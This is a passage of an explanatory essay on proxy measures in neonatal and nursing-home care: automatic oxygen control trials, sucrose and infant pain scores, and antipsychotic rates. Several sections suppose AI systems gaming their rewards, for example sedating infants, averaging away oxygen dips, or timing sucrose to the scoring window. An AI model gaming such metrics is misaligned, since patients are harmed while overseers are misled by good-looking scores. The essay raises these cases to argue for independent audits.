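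The 50% limit was an input measure, and it applied to every baby regardless of how well her lungs worked. Pulse oximeters later let doctors aim for a reading from the baby herself. The usual argument for measuring outcomes seems right here. But doctors still had to choose a target saturation without knowing which was best.

### More time in the target range

Most trials of automatic control have tested whether it keeps babies in the target range for longer, and it does. Cochrane's *Automated oxygen delivery for preterm infants with breathing difficulties*, a review of 18 trials with 457 infants, found that automatic control added 13.5 percentage points to the time in range compared with routine manual care (95% CI 11.7 to 15.4). *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants* (Zhang, Du and Shi, 2024) pooled 16 trials with 431 infants and found a similar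 increase of 11.9 points (95% CI 9.0 to 14.9).

Much of the gain came from babies spending less time with too much oxygen. Zhang and colleagues found that time above the range fell by about seven percentage points. Time below a saturation of 80%, which is dangerously low, fell by only about one percentage point, and the babies' average saturation didn't change.

These trials were small, and in most of them each baby spent a day or less under each kind of control, which is far too short to show whether either is better for the eyes or lungs. Among the trials Cochrane reviewed, none comparing automatic with routine manual control measured deaths in hospital, and only one, with 39 infants, measured severe retinopathy. Manufacturers or distributors of the devices funded six of the 18 trials.

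Longer use may also give different results. Kaltsogianni and colleagues describe a 28-day trial in which babies under automatic control at first spent more time below the range than babies under manual control, though the difference later shrank. The trial is weak evidence because it had only 23 babies, but a one-day study of older babies could not have detected the problem.

### The FiO2-C trial

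In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) report a trial meant to settle whether spending more time in the target oxygen range makes babies healthier. The trial, called FiO2-C for control of the fraction of inspired oxygen, enrolled 1,082 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks in 32 intensive care units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK between 2018 and 2023. Half received routine manual care alone, and half also received automatic control, with nurses still free to intervene.

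The main outcome was whether a baby died or had at least one of three major complications: necrotising enterocolitis (a severe bowel disease), bronchopulmonary dysplasia (chronic lung disease) or severe retinopathy.

| Outcome | Automatic control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Death or any major complication | 39% | 41% |
| Death | 9% | 9% |
| Necrotising enterocolitis | 5% | 7% |
| Bronchopulmonary dysplasia | 21% | 23% |
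| Severe retinopathy | 18% | 19% |

The adjusted odds ratio for the main outcome was 0.90 (97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24), where values below 1 favour automatic control. If 41% of babies have this outcome under manual control, the interval corresponds to about 31% to 47% under automatic control.

There was also no sign that automatic control harmed the infants. Serious adverse events were about as common with it (197) as without it (192). The hospitals reported four serious incidents involving the software, apparently without harm to the infants. Franz and colleagues conclude that automatic control did not improve clinical outcomes, but that hospitals might consider it safe to use for reducing staff workload.

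The trial was also designed to follow the children to age two and count deaths and disabilities, and those results could change the assessment of automatic control. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* mentions an earlier comparison within a single unit, which found no significant difference in development at two years between children treated before and after the unit adopted automatic control.

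### Why the babies may not have benefited

The trial was too small because recruitment went badly and the organisers stopped at fewer than half of the 2,340 infants they had wanted. König, Stauch and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial*, calculated that with about 1,000 infants the trial had only a 38% chance of detecting the effect the organisers had planned for, a reduction in the main outcome from 50% to 44%. That reduction is an odds ratio of about 0.79, which is well inside the confidence interval.

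It's worth looking at where that hope came from. König and colleagues assumed that swings in oxygen caused some share $p$ of the bad outcomes and that automatic control would remove some share $q$ of the swings, so that

$$\text{relative reduction in bad outcomes} = p \times q.$$

They put both shares between 25% and 50%. If one is 50% and the other 25%, the reduction is 12.5%, which is the figure they used. If both are 25%, it is about 6%. The trial observed a difference close to that, though chance could easily have produced it too. A reduction of that size would be worth having, but even 2,340 infants would probably have been too few to detect it.

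A second possibility is that $p$ is much smaller than anybody assumed, because time in range has only a weak effect on health. König and colleagues cite data from the Canadian Oxygen Trial, in which the risk of late death or disability ranged from about 30% to about 75% depending on how long a baby's saturation was below 80%. But babies with the worst lungs probably have the most dips in oxygen, and they are also more likely to die for other reasons. If bad lungs cause both the dips and the deaths, smoothing out the dips will do less good than the correlation suggests. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, because low oxygen was a good warning sign when nobody could control it very precisely, but a machine can prevent the dips without healing the lungs.

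Time in range is also a crude summary of what happens to a baby. With a target of 91–95%, a minute at 90% counts the same as a minute at 70%. Saturation measured at the skin may also be a poor guide to oxygen levels in the organs. Kaltsogianni and colleagues describe two small trials in which automatic control increased time in range by seven and nine percentage points but made no significant difference to the oxygenation of the babies' tissues.

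The manual care may have been unusually good, leaving little for automatic control to improve. When Cochrane compared automatic control with manual care by extra staff, automatic control's advantage was only about seven points, and with just 19 infants, the true difference could have been zero. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial of oxygen control may well be more careful with oxygen than most. König and colleagues planned to check this by comparing hospitals according to the quality of their routine care. If this explanation is right, automatic control would help most in understaffed units.

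Finally, some of the ventilators may have worked better than others, since the hospitals used three types, each with its own algorithm. LMU Klinikum's *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026), a press release from one of the participating hospitals, reports that the type used on its own wards cut dangerous lung complications by 35%. But three devices and four outcomes give twelve comparisons. If automatic control did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant benefit. Someone should test that ventilator in a new trial before anyone relies on the result.

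These explanations are compatible, and low statistical power is surely part of the answer. But the trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, so a designer who had assumed that twelve more percentage points of time in range must save many babies would probably have been wrong.

### Which range to aim for

Another explanation is that the machines were set to the wrong range. In FiO2-C, staff in both groups followed their own hospital's oxygen guidelines, so the trial couldn't show whether those guidelines were good. Other researchers had already compared ranges directly.

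The largest dispute was over whether to aim for an oxygen saturation in the high 80s or the low 90s. Carlo and colleagues ran SUPPORT, an American trial that randomly assigned 1,316 infants to a target of 85–89% or 91–95%. They altered the oximeters so that staff wouldn't know which group a baby was in. When the display showed 90%, the true figure was 87% in one group and 93% in the other, so nurses who aimed for 88–92% on every screen were aiming for different true saturations in the two groups.

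Among survivors, 8.6% of the lower group had severe retinopathy, compared with 17.9% of the higher group. But 19.9% of the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the higher group, which is roughly one extra death for every two cases of severe retinopathy prevented.

SUPPORT's main outcome combined death and severe retinopathy, counting them equally. Slightly fewer babies in the lower range had either outcome (28.3% against 32.1%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Based on these results, an AI system choosing the range to minimise the combined outcome would have favoured the one in which more babies died.

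Askie, Darlow and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability*, pooled the individual records of 4,965 infants from SUPPORT and four similar trials, a project known as NeOProM. By about two years of age, 19.9% of the lower-target group had died, against 17.1% of the higher-target group. Severe bowel disease was also more common in the lower-target group (9.2% against 6.9%), while treatment for retinopathy was less common (10.9% against 14.9%). The groups did not differ significantly in severe visual impairment, or in the proportion who died or had a major disability (53.5% against 51.6%).

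Suppose a designer scores each range by adding up deaths and treated cases of retinopathy, and counts each death as $w$ times as bad as a treated case. The lower range has 2.8 percentage points more deaths and 4.0 points less treated retinopathy, so it wins if

$$2.8\,w < 4.0,$$

that is, if $w$ is below about 1.4. Few parents would think a baby's death only 1.4 times as bad as an eye disease that needed treatment but led to no detectable increase in blindness. With these figures the higher range seems clearly better. But the figures don't choose it without $w$, and a designer who never writes down a value for $w$ has still picked one. The choice would be much harder if the alternative to death were a severe lifelong disability.

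Askie and colleagues also note that the difference in deaths would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested, though they still consider it the best available guide. The Canadian investigators drew a different lesson from their own trial. *Researchers remain uncertain of ideal SpO2 levels in preterm infants* quotes their advice to aim anywhere between 85% and 95% while strictly enforcing the alarm limits.

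The choice of target range also affects the score. A baby who spends an hour at 87% oxygen saturation is in range for the whole hour if the target is 85–95%, and for none of it if the target is 91–95%. A hospital could therefore improve its time in range just by widening the range.

The measured rate of bronchopulmonary dysplasia can depend on the saturation target, because one common definition is that a baby is still receiving extra oxygen at 36 weeks, counted from the mother's last period. Staff aiming for a lower saturation will give less oxygen to a baby with the same lungs, so fewer babies can meet this definition even if their lungs are no healthier. In SUPPORT, 37.6% of the lower-target group and 46.7% of the higher-target group met it. Carlo and colleagues also used a stricter definition, which required doctors to try taking babies off oxygen if they were receiving only a little.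 Under that definition, the rates were 38.0% and 41.7%, and the difference was not significant. FiO2-C used a strict definition of this kind.

### When the sensor is wrong

During the NeOProM trials, investigators discovered a fault in the oximeters' calibration software, and three of the five trials switched to a corrected version. The risk of death in the lower-target group was 1.06 times that in the higher-target group with the original software, and 1.38 times with the corrected software. One possible reason for the change is that the faulty readings had made the two groups' oxygen levels more similar than intended, but the investigators still disagree about whether the software explains the result.

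Errors that vary with skin colour are more worrying because they affect some babies more than others. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five fingertip devices, none of them neonatal probes, against the true saturation of the blood. On average, they read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with dark skin than for a patient with light skin. *Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis* describes an American study of 294 preterm infants that found a modest, consistent difference in error between Black and White babies. The oximeter also missed low oxygen more often in Black babies. That study used the race recorded on birth certificates instead of measuring skin tone, and not every study of newborns has found a difference.

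An oximeter error of 1.5 points is a quarter of the gap between the two saturation targets in the NeOProM trials, which were only six points apart. The error has a worse effect when a controller acts on the reading than when the reading is only charted. If the oximeter reads too high, the controller will reduce the oxygen until the reading is on target and then hold the baby's true saturation slightly too low for weeks, and a better controller will do this more consistently.

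The machine's own records would look perfect, because the time in range is calculated from the same faulty sensor. To find the error, somebody has to take blood from an artery and measure its oxygen directly. This would be a held-out audit, meaning an independent check using a measure that the system is not rewarded for. It can't be done often, because the babies are small (those in the NeOProM trials weighed about 830 grams on average at birth) and don't have much blood to spare. Infrequent checks can still find an error that is always in the same direction.

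### Measuring oxygen in the brain

If saturation at the skin is too far removed from what matters, doctors can measure oxygen closer to the organ they want to protect, as cerebral oximetry does for the brain. In SafeBoosC-III, a trial at 70 hospitals in 17 countries, researchers randomly assigned 1,601 extremely preterm infants to usual care or to treatment guided by cerebral oximetry for the first three days of life. Doctors and nurses got an additional reading and decided how to respond to it, so this was not closed-loop control.

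By 36 weeks, the extra reading from cerebral oximetry hadn't reduced deaths or severe brain injury. *Cerebral Oximetry in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2026) gives the two-year results for the hospitals that took part in the follow-up. Death or moderate or severe disability occurred in 47.1% of the children whose treatment used cerebral oximetry and 48.0% of those who had usual care (relative risk 0.96, 97.5% CI 0.85 to 1.07). The two groups' average scores on a test of cognitive development were 92.8 and 93.2, respectively.

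This result, like that of FiO2-C, is compatible with a modest effect on death and disability. It allows at most a very small effect on cognition, because the confidence interval rules out an average gain of more than about three points on a test where children's scores typically vary by 17.

Oxygen in the brain may still be important despite this result. The reading may be inaccurate, three days may be too short, or doctors may lack a treatment that corrects low brain oxygen without doing harm elsewhere. Whichever explanation is right, the designer of an objective can choose a measure closer to what matters and find that steering by it still doesn't help.

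### What a saturation target can justify

Oxygen saturation is a reasonable target for the machines that hospitals now use. The machine can measure it within seconds, extreme values in either direction are dangerous, and researchers have compared target ranges by rates of death and disease. The machine also controls only the oxygen fraction, and nurses can override it.

A more capable system would have more ways to improve its score. Suppose an AI system also controlled the ventilator's pressure, the baby's sedatives and the oximeter's settings, and its developers trained it to maximise time in range. It might learn to sedate babies so that they breathed more regularly, or to average the readings over a longer period so that brief dips disappeared from the record. FiO2-C provides no evidence that such a system would be safe, because none of the machines in the trial could do these things.

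*Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* raises the concern that automatic control may mask a baby's decline. If she develops an infection and her lungs get worse, the machine gives her more oxygen and her saturation stays at 93%. A nurse who had to keep turning up the oxygen by hand would probably notice. It's reassuring that in FiO2-C the babies in both groups died at similar ages and from similar causes. An easy precaution is to sound an alarm when the oxygen fraction keeps rising. This input is more informative than the outcome, saturation, because the machine holds saturation steady.

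The best-supported benefit of automatic control is less work for staff. Zhang and colleagues found that nurses made far fewer manual adjustments, and *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a similar system also reduced clinicians' workload in a trial with hospital patients in Colorado. This is a good reason for a hospital to buy the system, as long as it doesn't present the reduced workload as a proven benefit to the infants.

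Whether the babies benefit from the time saved depends on how the hospital uses it. Nurses could use it to feed and comfort the babies, or to check their faces and behaviour for signs of pain, which the oximeter doesn't measure. If the hospital instead employed fewer nurses, the time in range might stay just as high while the babies lost some of the other care that nurses used to give them.

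## Sugar solution and pain scores in newborn infants

Nurses often score a newborn's pain from its facial expression. The score is an observer rating, a judgement of someone's pain made by another person or by a machine, and it is the obvious quantity for an AI system in charge of pain relief to minimise. A little sugar solution on the baby's tongue lowers the score, but researchers have disagreed since 2010 about whether it also lowers the pain.

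Preterm infants in one review underwent an average of 12 painful procedures a day, and most received no pain relief (cited in *The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures*, Campbell-Yeo, Benoit and colleagues, 2022). One of the most common procedures is the heel lance, in which a spring-loaded blade cuts the heel so that staff can collect blood for a test.

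### How a pain score works

Researchers have devised many scales for newborns. One of the most widely used is the Premature Infant Pain Profile, or PIPP, which *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* describes as the most validated clinical pain tool for premature infants. It has seven items, each scored from 0 to 3:

$$\text{PIPP} = \underbrace{b + e + n}_{\text{face}} + \underbrace{h + o}_{\text{body}} + \underbrace{g + s}_{\text{context}}$$

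The facial items are a bulging brow ($b$), squeezed eyes ($e$) and deepened creases between nose and mouth ($n$). The bodily items are changes in heart rate ($h$) and oxygen saturation ($o$) from before the procedure. The last two items are the baby's gestational age ($g$) and whether she was awake or asleep beforehand ($s$). Very premature and sleeping babies react less to the same injury, so the scale gives them extra points. A revised version, the PIPP-R, changed how these points work so that they don't inflate a baby's score before anything has hurt her.

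The maximum PIPP-R score is 21. *Effect of parental touch on relieving acute procedural pain in neonates* (Hauck, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual interpretation, in which 1–6 is mild pain, 7–12 is moderate and anything higher is severe.

Trained raters apply the scale very consistently. When Hauck and colleagues had a fifth of their scores redone, agreement between raters was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The score also passes a simple validity test, because it is higher after a real heel lance than after a sham one, in which the researcher turns the lancet so the blade fires without touching the baby.

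Babies grimace when they are hungry or held down, as well as when they are in pain. Even if a pain score is reliably higher after a real cut than after a sham one, it may be misleading once babies are given a treatment, because the treatment could affect the grimace without affecting the pain.

### What sucrose does to the scores

Hospitals usually give sucrose (table sugar) as a 24% solution about two minutes before the procedure. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling* (Lord, Harding and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 systematic reviews of pain relief for newborns having blood taken. The main review of sucrose for heel lances covered 55 trials with 6,273 infants.

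Babies given sucrose scored 1.74 points lower on the PIPP (95% CI 1.37 to 2.11) than babies in control groups 30 seconds after a heel lance, and 2.14 points lower after a minute. The effect at 30 seconds was clearer in preterm infants (1.88 points) than in term infants (0.87 points, with an interval that just includes zero), although term infants given sucrose scored two points lower on a different scale. Lord and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall result as moderate and conclude that sucrose effectively reduces pain.

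They also found little or no difference in heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen saturation during the lance. Those estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the improvement in the score comes from changes in the baby's facial expression. Either a drug that relieved pain or one that only relaxed the face could have this effect.

### The 2010 trial

Slater and colleagues (2010) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by recording responses in the brain and leg as well as the face. They randomly assigned 59 newborns at University College Hospital in London to receive sucrose or sterile water before a heel lance that the babies needed anyway. Each baby received half a millilitre of solution by syringe about two minutes before the lance (ISRCTN, *A clinical study investigating sucrose as a pain reliever in infants*). The parents, clinicians and researchers did not know which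 solution a baby had received.

The brain measure was an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. When a blade cuts a newborn's heel, a wave appears at the top of the head about half a second later. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) reports that the wave grows with the intensity of the injury and doesn't appear after sounds, flashes of light or ordinary touch. Researchers call it noxious-evoked brain activity, where "noxious" means that the stimulus damages tissue or threatens to. To measure the leg's response, Slater's team recorded from a thigh muscle that contracts when the baby pulls her foot away, a reflex that runs through the spinal cord.

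Twenty babies given sucrose and 24 given water had usable brain recordings.

| Measure | Sucrose | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average PIPP score | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Babies with no change in facial expression | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Noxious-evoked brain activity | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant and would move the average baby from moderate to mild pain on the PIPP-R's bands. Brain activity was slightly higher with sucrose, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.46$). The leg reflex didn't differ significantly in size or timing. Slater and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret the lower scores as pain relief.

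### Two readings of the result

In Slater's interpretation, sucrose suppresses the expression of pain, so the baby grimaces less even though the injury sends the same signal through the nerves to the brain. Campbell-Yeo and colleagues describe a similar result in rat pups. Morphine and pentobarbital, a sedative, had similar effects on the pups' behaviour when they were in pain, but only morphine blunted a response specific to the injury. An observer scoring the pups' behaviour could therefore not have told the painkiller from the sedative.

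The other reading is that sucrose does relieve pain and the brain measure misses it, perhaps because the trial had too few infants. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, an editorial published alongside the trial criticised it for measuring too small an area of the brain, recording for too short a time and including too few infants. The objection about numbers is a good one, because the 2010 trial could not rule out a worthwhile effect on its own brain measure. Lord and colleagues give the difference in brain activity as 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The average with water was 0.08, so a fall of 0.05 would be a reduction of about 60%, and Slater's group later treated a reduction of 40% as clinically meaningful.

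Moultrie, Slater and Hartley (2017), in *Improving the treatment of infant pain*, reply that the brain and reflex measures seem more sensitive than facial expression, so insensitivity probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Even if EEG is sensitive, though, measurements from 44 babies still give a wide interval.

Pain is an unpleasant experience, but a brain wave half a second after the cut may show only that the signal reached the brain. Sucrose could make the next few minutes less unpleasant without changing that wave. Lord and colleagues found low-certainty evidence that babies given sucrose reached their first quiet interval about 53 seconds sooner after they began crying. Broom's measure counts how long pain lasts as well as its intensity, so by that measure this could be a large benefit that the brain recording would not detect.

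*Effectiveness of Sucrose Versus Breast Milk as Non-Pharmacological Measures* (2026) suggests that sugar may lower pain scores because its sweet taste makes the body release its own opioids. Even morphine has not clearly reduced the brain's response in infants, though one might expect opioids to do so. Gursul and colleagues describe a trial of oral morphine, called Poppi, that found no change in either brain activity or PIPP-R scores after a heel lance. The investigators stopped the trial early because the drug caused serious breathing problems, so it was too small to show whether morphine worked.

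Other brain studies of sugar solutions conflict. Gursul and colleagues cite two that used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to measure blood and oxygen in the brain. In both, sugar calmed the babies without any apparent effect on pain processing. In a third spectroscopy study, glucose weakened or blocked the brain's response to a heel lance. In a separate EEG study, sucrose reduced a change in activity on the right side of the forehead. Gursul and colleagues trust the 2010 result more because that trial isolated the part of the signal specific to injury. Their argument is fair, but Slater is an author of both reviews that defend her trial.

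### Trials of touch and breastfeeding

If brain activity is a good guide to pain, it should help identify treatments that work better than sugar. Gentle stroking had the most encouraging early results. In two pilot studies, a researcher brushed the baby's skin at about three centimetres per second, a speed that stimulates nerve fibres associated with pleasant touch, and noxious-evoked brain activity was about 40% lower.

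Hauck and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, called Petal, in which parents did the stroking. They used a newer way of measuring the brain's response, which fits a standard waveform $T(t)$ to each baby's recording $x(t)$ between about 400 and 700 milliseconds after the lance:

$$x(t) \approx \beta\,T(t).$$

The fitted $\beta$ is the size of the response, and a value of 1 is typical for a heel lance in an infant at term. Of 112 babies, half had their leg stroked for ten seconds before the lance and half had it stroked afterwards. In the babies stroked beforehand, the average $\beta$ was 0.11 lower (95% CI from 0.42 lower to 0.20 higher) and the average PIPP-R score was 1.10 points higher. Both differences could have been due to chance.

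Too much time may have passed between the parents' stroking and the lance. The median was 17 seconds from the start of the stroking, and in adults a delay of five seconds weakens the effect. Hauck and colleagues also suspect that following an animation on a screen made the stroking mechanical. But the pilots were small, and small studies often find effects that later disappear.

Skin-to-skin contact, in which a parent holds the baby in only a nappy against a bare chest, lowers pain scores more than sucrose does. Lord and colleagues put the reduction at 3.47 PIPP points 30 seconds after a heel lance. Evidence from brain recordings is more limited. *The impact of parental contact upon cortical noxious-related activity in human neonates* (Jones, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues, 2020) compared nine infants held skin-to-skin, nine held in clothes and nine lying in a cot. The brain's response was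 smallest in the skin-to-skin group (5.9 microvolts, against 8.2 in the cot and 12.5 in clothes), but only the difference between the two held groups was statistically significant. Mothers chose how to hold their babies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In a 2021 trial, Benoit, Newman and colleagues randomly assigned healthy term infants to breastfeeding or sucrose. Pain scores were low in both groups and did not differ significantly. Heart rate and oxygen returned to normal after an average of 18 seconds with breastfeeding and 71 seconds with sucrose, but each group had fewer than 20 babies, and recovery times varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The investigators thought the two treatments might affect the brain differently. Campbell-Yeo and colleagues designed a larger study to compare skin-to-skin contact and sucrose in 126 preterm infants, enough to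 detect a 30% difference, with brain activity as the main outcome.

### Machines that learn from the scores

Nurses can't watch every baby all the time, and filling in a seven-item scale takes time. Researchers have therefore trained AI systems to recognise pain from video and sound. Training usually requires labelled examples, and adults supply the labels because babies can't.

Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026), in *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, recorded 1,000 newborns in a Turkish hospital for a minute each. Three researchers scored a segment of three to five seconds from each recording on another scale, the N-PASS. Their agreement was high (kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.91 and 0.95), and one researcher's scores became the labels. One neural network learned from the pictures and another from the sound, and the system combined their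 outputs. It trained on 800 babies. When tested on 100 others, it correctly judged whether pain was present 82% of the time.

*Artificial Intelligence for Infant Pain Detection* (Mustafa, Zain and colleagues, 2026) reviews 153 articles on such systems. The best models reached about 95% accuracy on a collection of 25,000 images from 120 infants. That is roughly 200 images per baby, so the figure shows how well the models work on new babies only if the babies in the test images were not also used in training. On images from real heel pricks, a model reached 87% accuracy but only 75% on the F1 score, which falls when a system misses painful cases or raises false alarms. Sorting video into four levels of pain was harder, at 66%. Mustafa and colleagues add that few systems have been tested much outside the hospital or dataset where they were developed.

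In all these figures, "accuracy" normally means agreement with somebody's label. Suppose a machine agrees with the raters a share $a$ of the time, and the raters are right about whether the baby is in pain a share $q$ of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the machine is right about the pain with probability

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With $a = 0.82$ and $q = 0.8$, this is about 0.69. If the machine improves until it always agrees with the raters, it will be right 80% of the time, as often as they are. Nobody knows the true value of $q$, because newborns can't report their pain.

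A machine trained on a thousand recordings can average out random mistakes, such as a tired rater sometimes writing 4 instead of 5, and become more consistent than the rater. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that raters always make in the same direction. In Slater's trial, seven of the 20 babies given sucrose showed no change in expression after a blade cut their heels. If those babies were in as much pain as the others, a machine that imitated facial ratings perfectly would get all seven wrong, and its scores would be marked correct against a test set labelled the same way.

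Acikgoz and colleagues excluded babies who had received painkillers or sedatives in the previous 24 hours. This is sensible for a first study, but the 82% figure therefore doesn't cover babies whose expressions a drug has changed. A system that gives pain relief will constantly be assessing babies it has just treated.

A system trained without human labels can still depend on human assumptions about what pain looks like. El Othmani and Naouali (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, trained a system on 50,000 computer-generated examples of pain, partly to avoid collecting data from people who cannot consent, such as newborns and adults with severe dementia. It reached 81.5% accuracy on 120 newborns. But the generator produced faces with lowered brows and tightened eyes because researchers had already decided that pain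 looks like this, so the assumption was in the simulator instead of the labels.

### What a system rewarded for low scores would learn

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose the pain relief for every heel lance and rewards it for a low pain score 30 seconds after the lance. These are its main options, with their effects on pain scores as reported by Lord and colleagues and in Petal.

| Treatment | Change in PIPP or PIPP-R | Effect on the brain's response |
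|---|---|---|
| Skin-to-skin contact | −3.47 | Smaller than when held in clothes, in a small non-randomised study |
| Opioids | −2.58 | No change with morphine, in a trial stopped early |
| Sucrose | −1.74 | No change detected in the 2010 trial |
| Local anaesthetic cream | +0.27, not significant | Smaller, after mild experimental pricks |
| Ten seconds of stroking by a parent | +1.10, not significant | No significant change |

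The system would do some good. It would learn to recommend skin-to-skin contact when a parent is there, which is probably one of the best options on any measure. But parents aren't always in the ward, and opioids roughly triple the risk of pauses in breathing. The system would learn to give sucrose whenever neither option was available and safe.

The system would also learn to time the dose so that pain is scored when sucrose has its peak effect, which *Effectiveness of Sucrose Versus Breast Milk* puts within two minutes of the dose. Squeezing the heel to collect blood often comes later. In Petal, staff waited at least 30 seconds before squeezing so that it wouldn't affect the score. A reward based on the same window would leave out any pain from the squeezing. Adding a dummy would lower the score further, since Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and safety of combined oral sucrose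 and nonnutritive sucking*, found that sucrose with sucking lowered scores more than sucrose alone.

The system would have no reason to use local anaesthetic cream, because the cream barely changes the score. This could be a serious mistake, since Moultrie and colleagues report that tetracaine, a strong local anaesthetic, significantly reduces noxious-evoked brain activity. Trials using behavioural scores have given mixed results for such creams, possibly because babies still cry at being held down. The creams may also not reach deep enough to help with a real lance.

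The system would also not learn to do fewer heel lances. If its reward depends only on the average pain score per lance, cancelling an unnecessary blood test would not increase the reward. Giving repeated doses of sucrose would not reduce it, even though Gursul and colleagues cite research linking repeated doses to altered development in preterm infants.

A system with more drugs available could do much worse. If it paralysed a baby with suxamethonium, an example from Practical Ethics, a recogniser that used only video and sound would rate her as perfectly comfortable. The full PIPP is a little safer because it includes heart rate, which might still rise.

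A held-out audit could expose these problems. An auditor could record brain activity during a random sample of heel lances and compare babies treated by the system with babies receiving ordinary care. If sucrose had lowered the scores without changing the brain's response, the hospital would know that lower scores might not mean less pain. The auditor could also test local anaesthetic and find a benefit that did not show up in the scores.

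Such an audit takes effort. Hauck and colleagues calculated that they needed 102 babies for a 90% chance of detecting a 40% reduction. They lost more recordings than expected and ended with 82 usable ones from 112 babies. A large hospital could do this as an occasional check, but could not use it to decide what an individual baby needs at a given moment.

### Whether brain activity is the better standard

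The audit would show that two measures disagreed, but someone would still have to decide which to trust. Practical Ethics warns against trusting the EEG over a baby's face just because it is more quantifiable and involves fancy equipment.

In adults, brain activity is some evidence of pain because it correlates with what people say about their pain. For infants, researchers have to assume that a similar link holds in a much less mature brain. The local anaesthetic result gives the measure only limited support, because anaesthetic cream blocks the signal at the skin and so should reduce any response that depends on the signal, whether or not that response closely reflects how the baby feels. A better test would use a treatment known to make pain less unpleasant without blocking the signal, but nobody has shown that any treatment does this in newborns.

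The measure also covers only some babies and some kinds of pain. Moultrie and colleagues report tests of the standard waveform in infants of 34 to 43 weeks' gestation, and they say it is not a gold standard. *Can Event-Related Potentials Evoked by Heel Lance Assess Pain Processing in Neonates?* reports that, among 46 infants, the response to a lance appeared less often in preterm babies than in those born at term. A missing wave in a baby of 26 weeks is therefore weak evidence that she feels nothing. The waveform also requires a sudden event with a known start time, so it can't be used to measure soreness after surgery.

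For now, the brain recordings are better evidence about whether a treatment blocks the signal from an injury, and behaviour may be better evidence about distress over the following minutes. Both matter to the baby. Slater and colleagues wanted hospitals to stop giving sucrose routinely, but Practical Ethics called this premature, which seems right on present evidence. Sucrose is cheap, its known side effects are minor, and a baby who settles sooner may well be better off even if the cut hurt just as much. The danger is that hospitals, or AI systems that rely on the scores, will treat the pain as a solved problem and stop looking for something that works better.

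## Antipsychotic drug rates in American nursing homes

An antipsychotic drug can make a person with dementia quieter without making her feel any better, much as sucrose may stop a baby grimacing without relieving the pain. Since 2012, US regulators have tried to discourage this use by publishing the share of each nursing home's residents who receive the drugs. Some homes greatly improved their figures by recording schizophrenia in residents who didn't have it, even though input measures like this one are supposed to be hard to game.

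### Why staff give the drugs

Antipsychotics treat the delusions and hallucinations of schizophrenia and similar illnesses, and they can also sedate. People with dementia often become agitated, and some shout at or hit the people trying to help them. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old in the dementia unit of a senior living community in Michigan. On at least ten days in one month, she hit, kicked or elbowed aides who were changing, dressing or bathing her. The managers wanted permission to sedate her, but her sons fought the request.

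The case for sedation is strongest when somebody might get hurt, but *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) found that homes drugged people who were no danger to anyone. The report, by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, draws on inspection reports from 40 homes. One home in Pennsylvania gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 years old because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies". A home in Virginia gave one to a woman who yelled at night. Her family said she yelled when staff took a long time to answer her call light.

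Agitation may be the only way a resident can signal an infection, a full bladder or untreated pain. When one man with dementia seemed a little more agitated, his doctor raised his antipsychotic dose, and staff then discovered he had pneumonia. He came back from hospital much improved, even singing, but nobody reconsidered the higher dose. Another resident hated being sprayed with the shower nozzle and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup, but the home gave her antipsychotics and didn't include the cup in her care plan.

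The drugs also kill some of the people who take them. AAFP's *FDA Warns Against Off-Label Use of Antipsychotic Drugs* summarises the trials behind a 2005 warning from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Older patients with dementia who received an antipsychotic died at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of those who received a placebo, mostly from heart problems or infections. If three in a hundred patients would have died without the drug, about five would die with it. The Carlat Report notes that the FDA relied on placebo-controlled trials of four drugs, so the difference is unlikely to be just the result of doctors giving antipsychotics to sicker people.

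According to HHS OIG, the American Psychiatric Association sees little benefit in giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. It accepts them only when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient, and then only after trying other approaches, at the lowest dose and for a short time.

### Why regulators count prescriptions

If a regulator had scored homes on an outcome, such as how often residents shouted or hit someone, a home could have earned an excellent score by sedating everybody. Counting the drugs removes that incentive, and homes already record which drugs they give.

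The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It launched the measure in 2012 and added it in 2015 to the star rating, a public score of one to five stars for each home. The measure covers long-stay residents, who have lived in the home for at least 101 days. Until January 2026, CMS relied on a form called the Minimum Data Set, on which the home's own staff recorded how many days in the past week each resident had received an antipsychotic. The formula was

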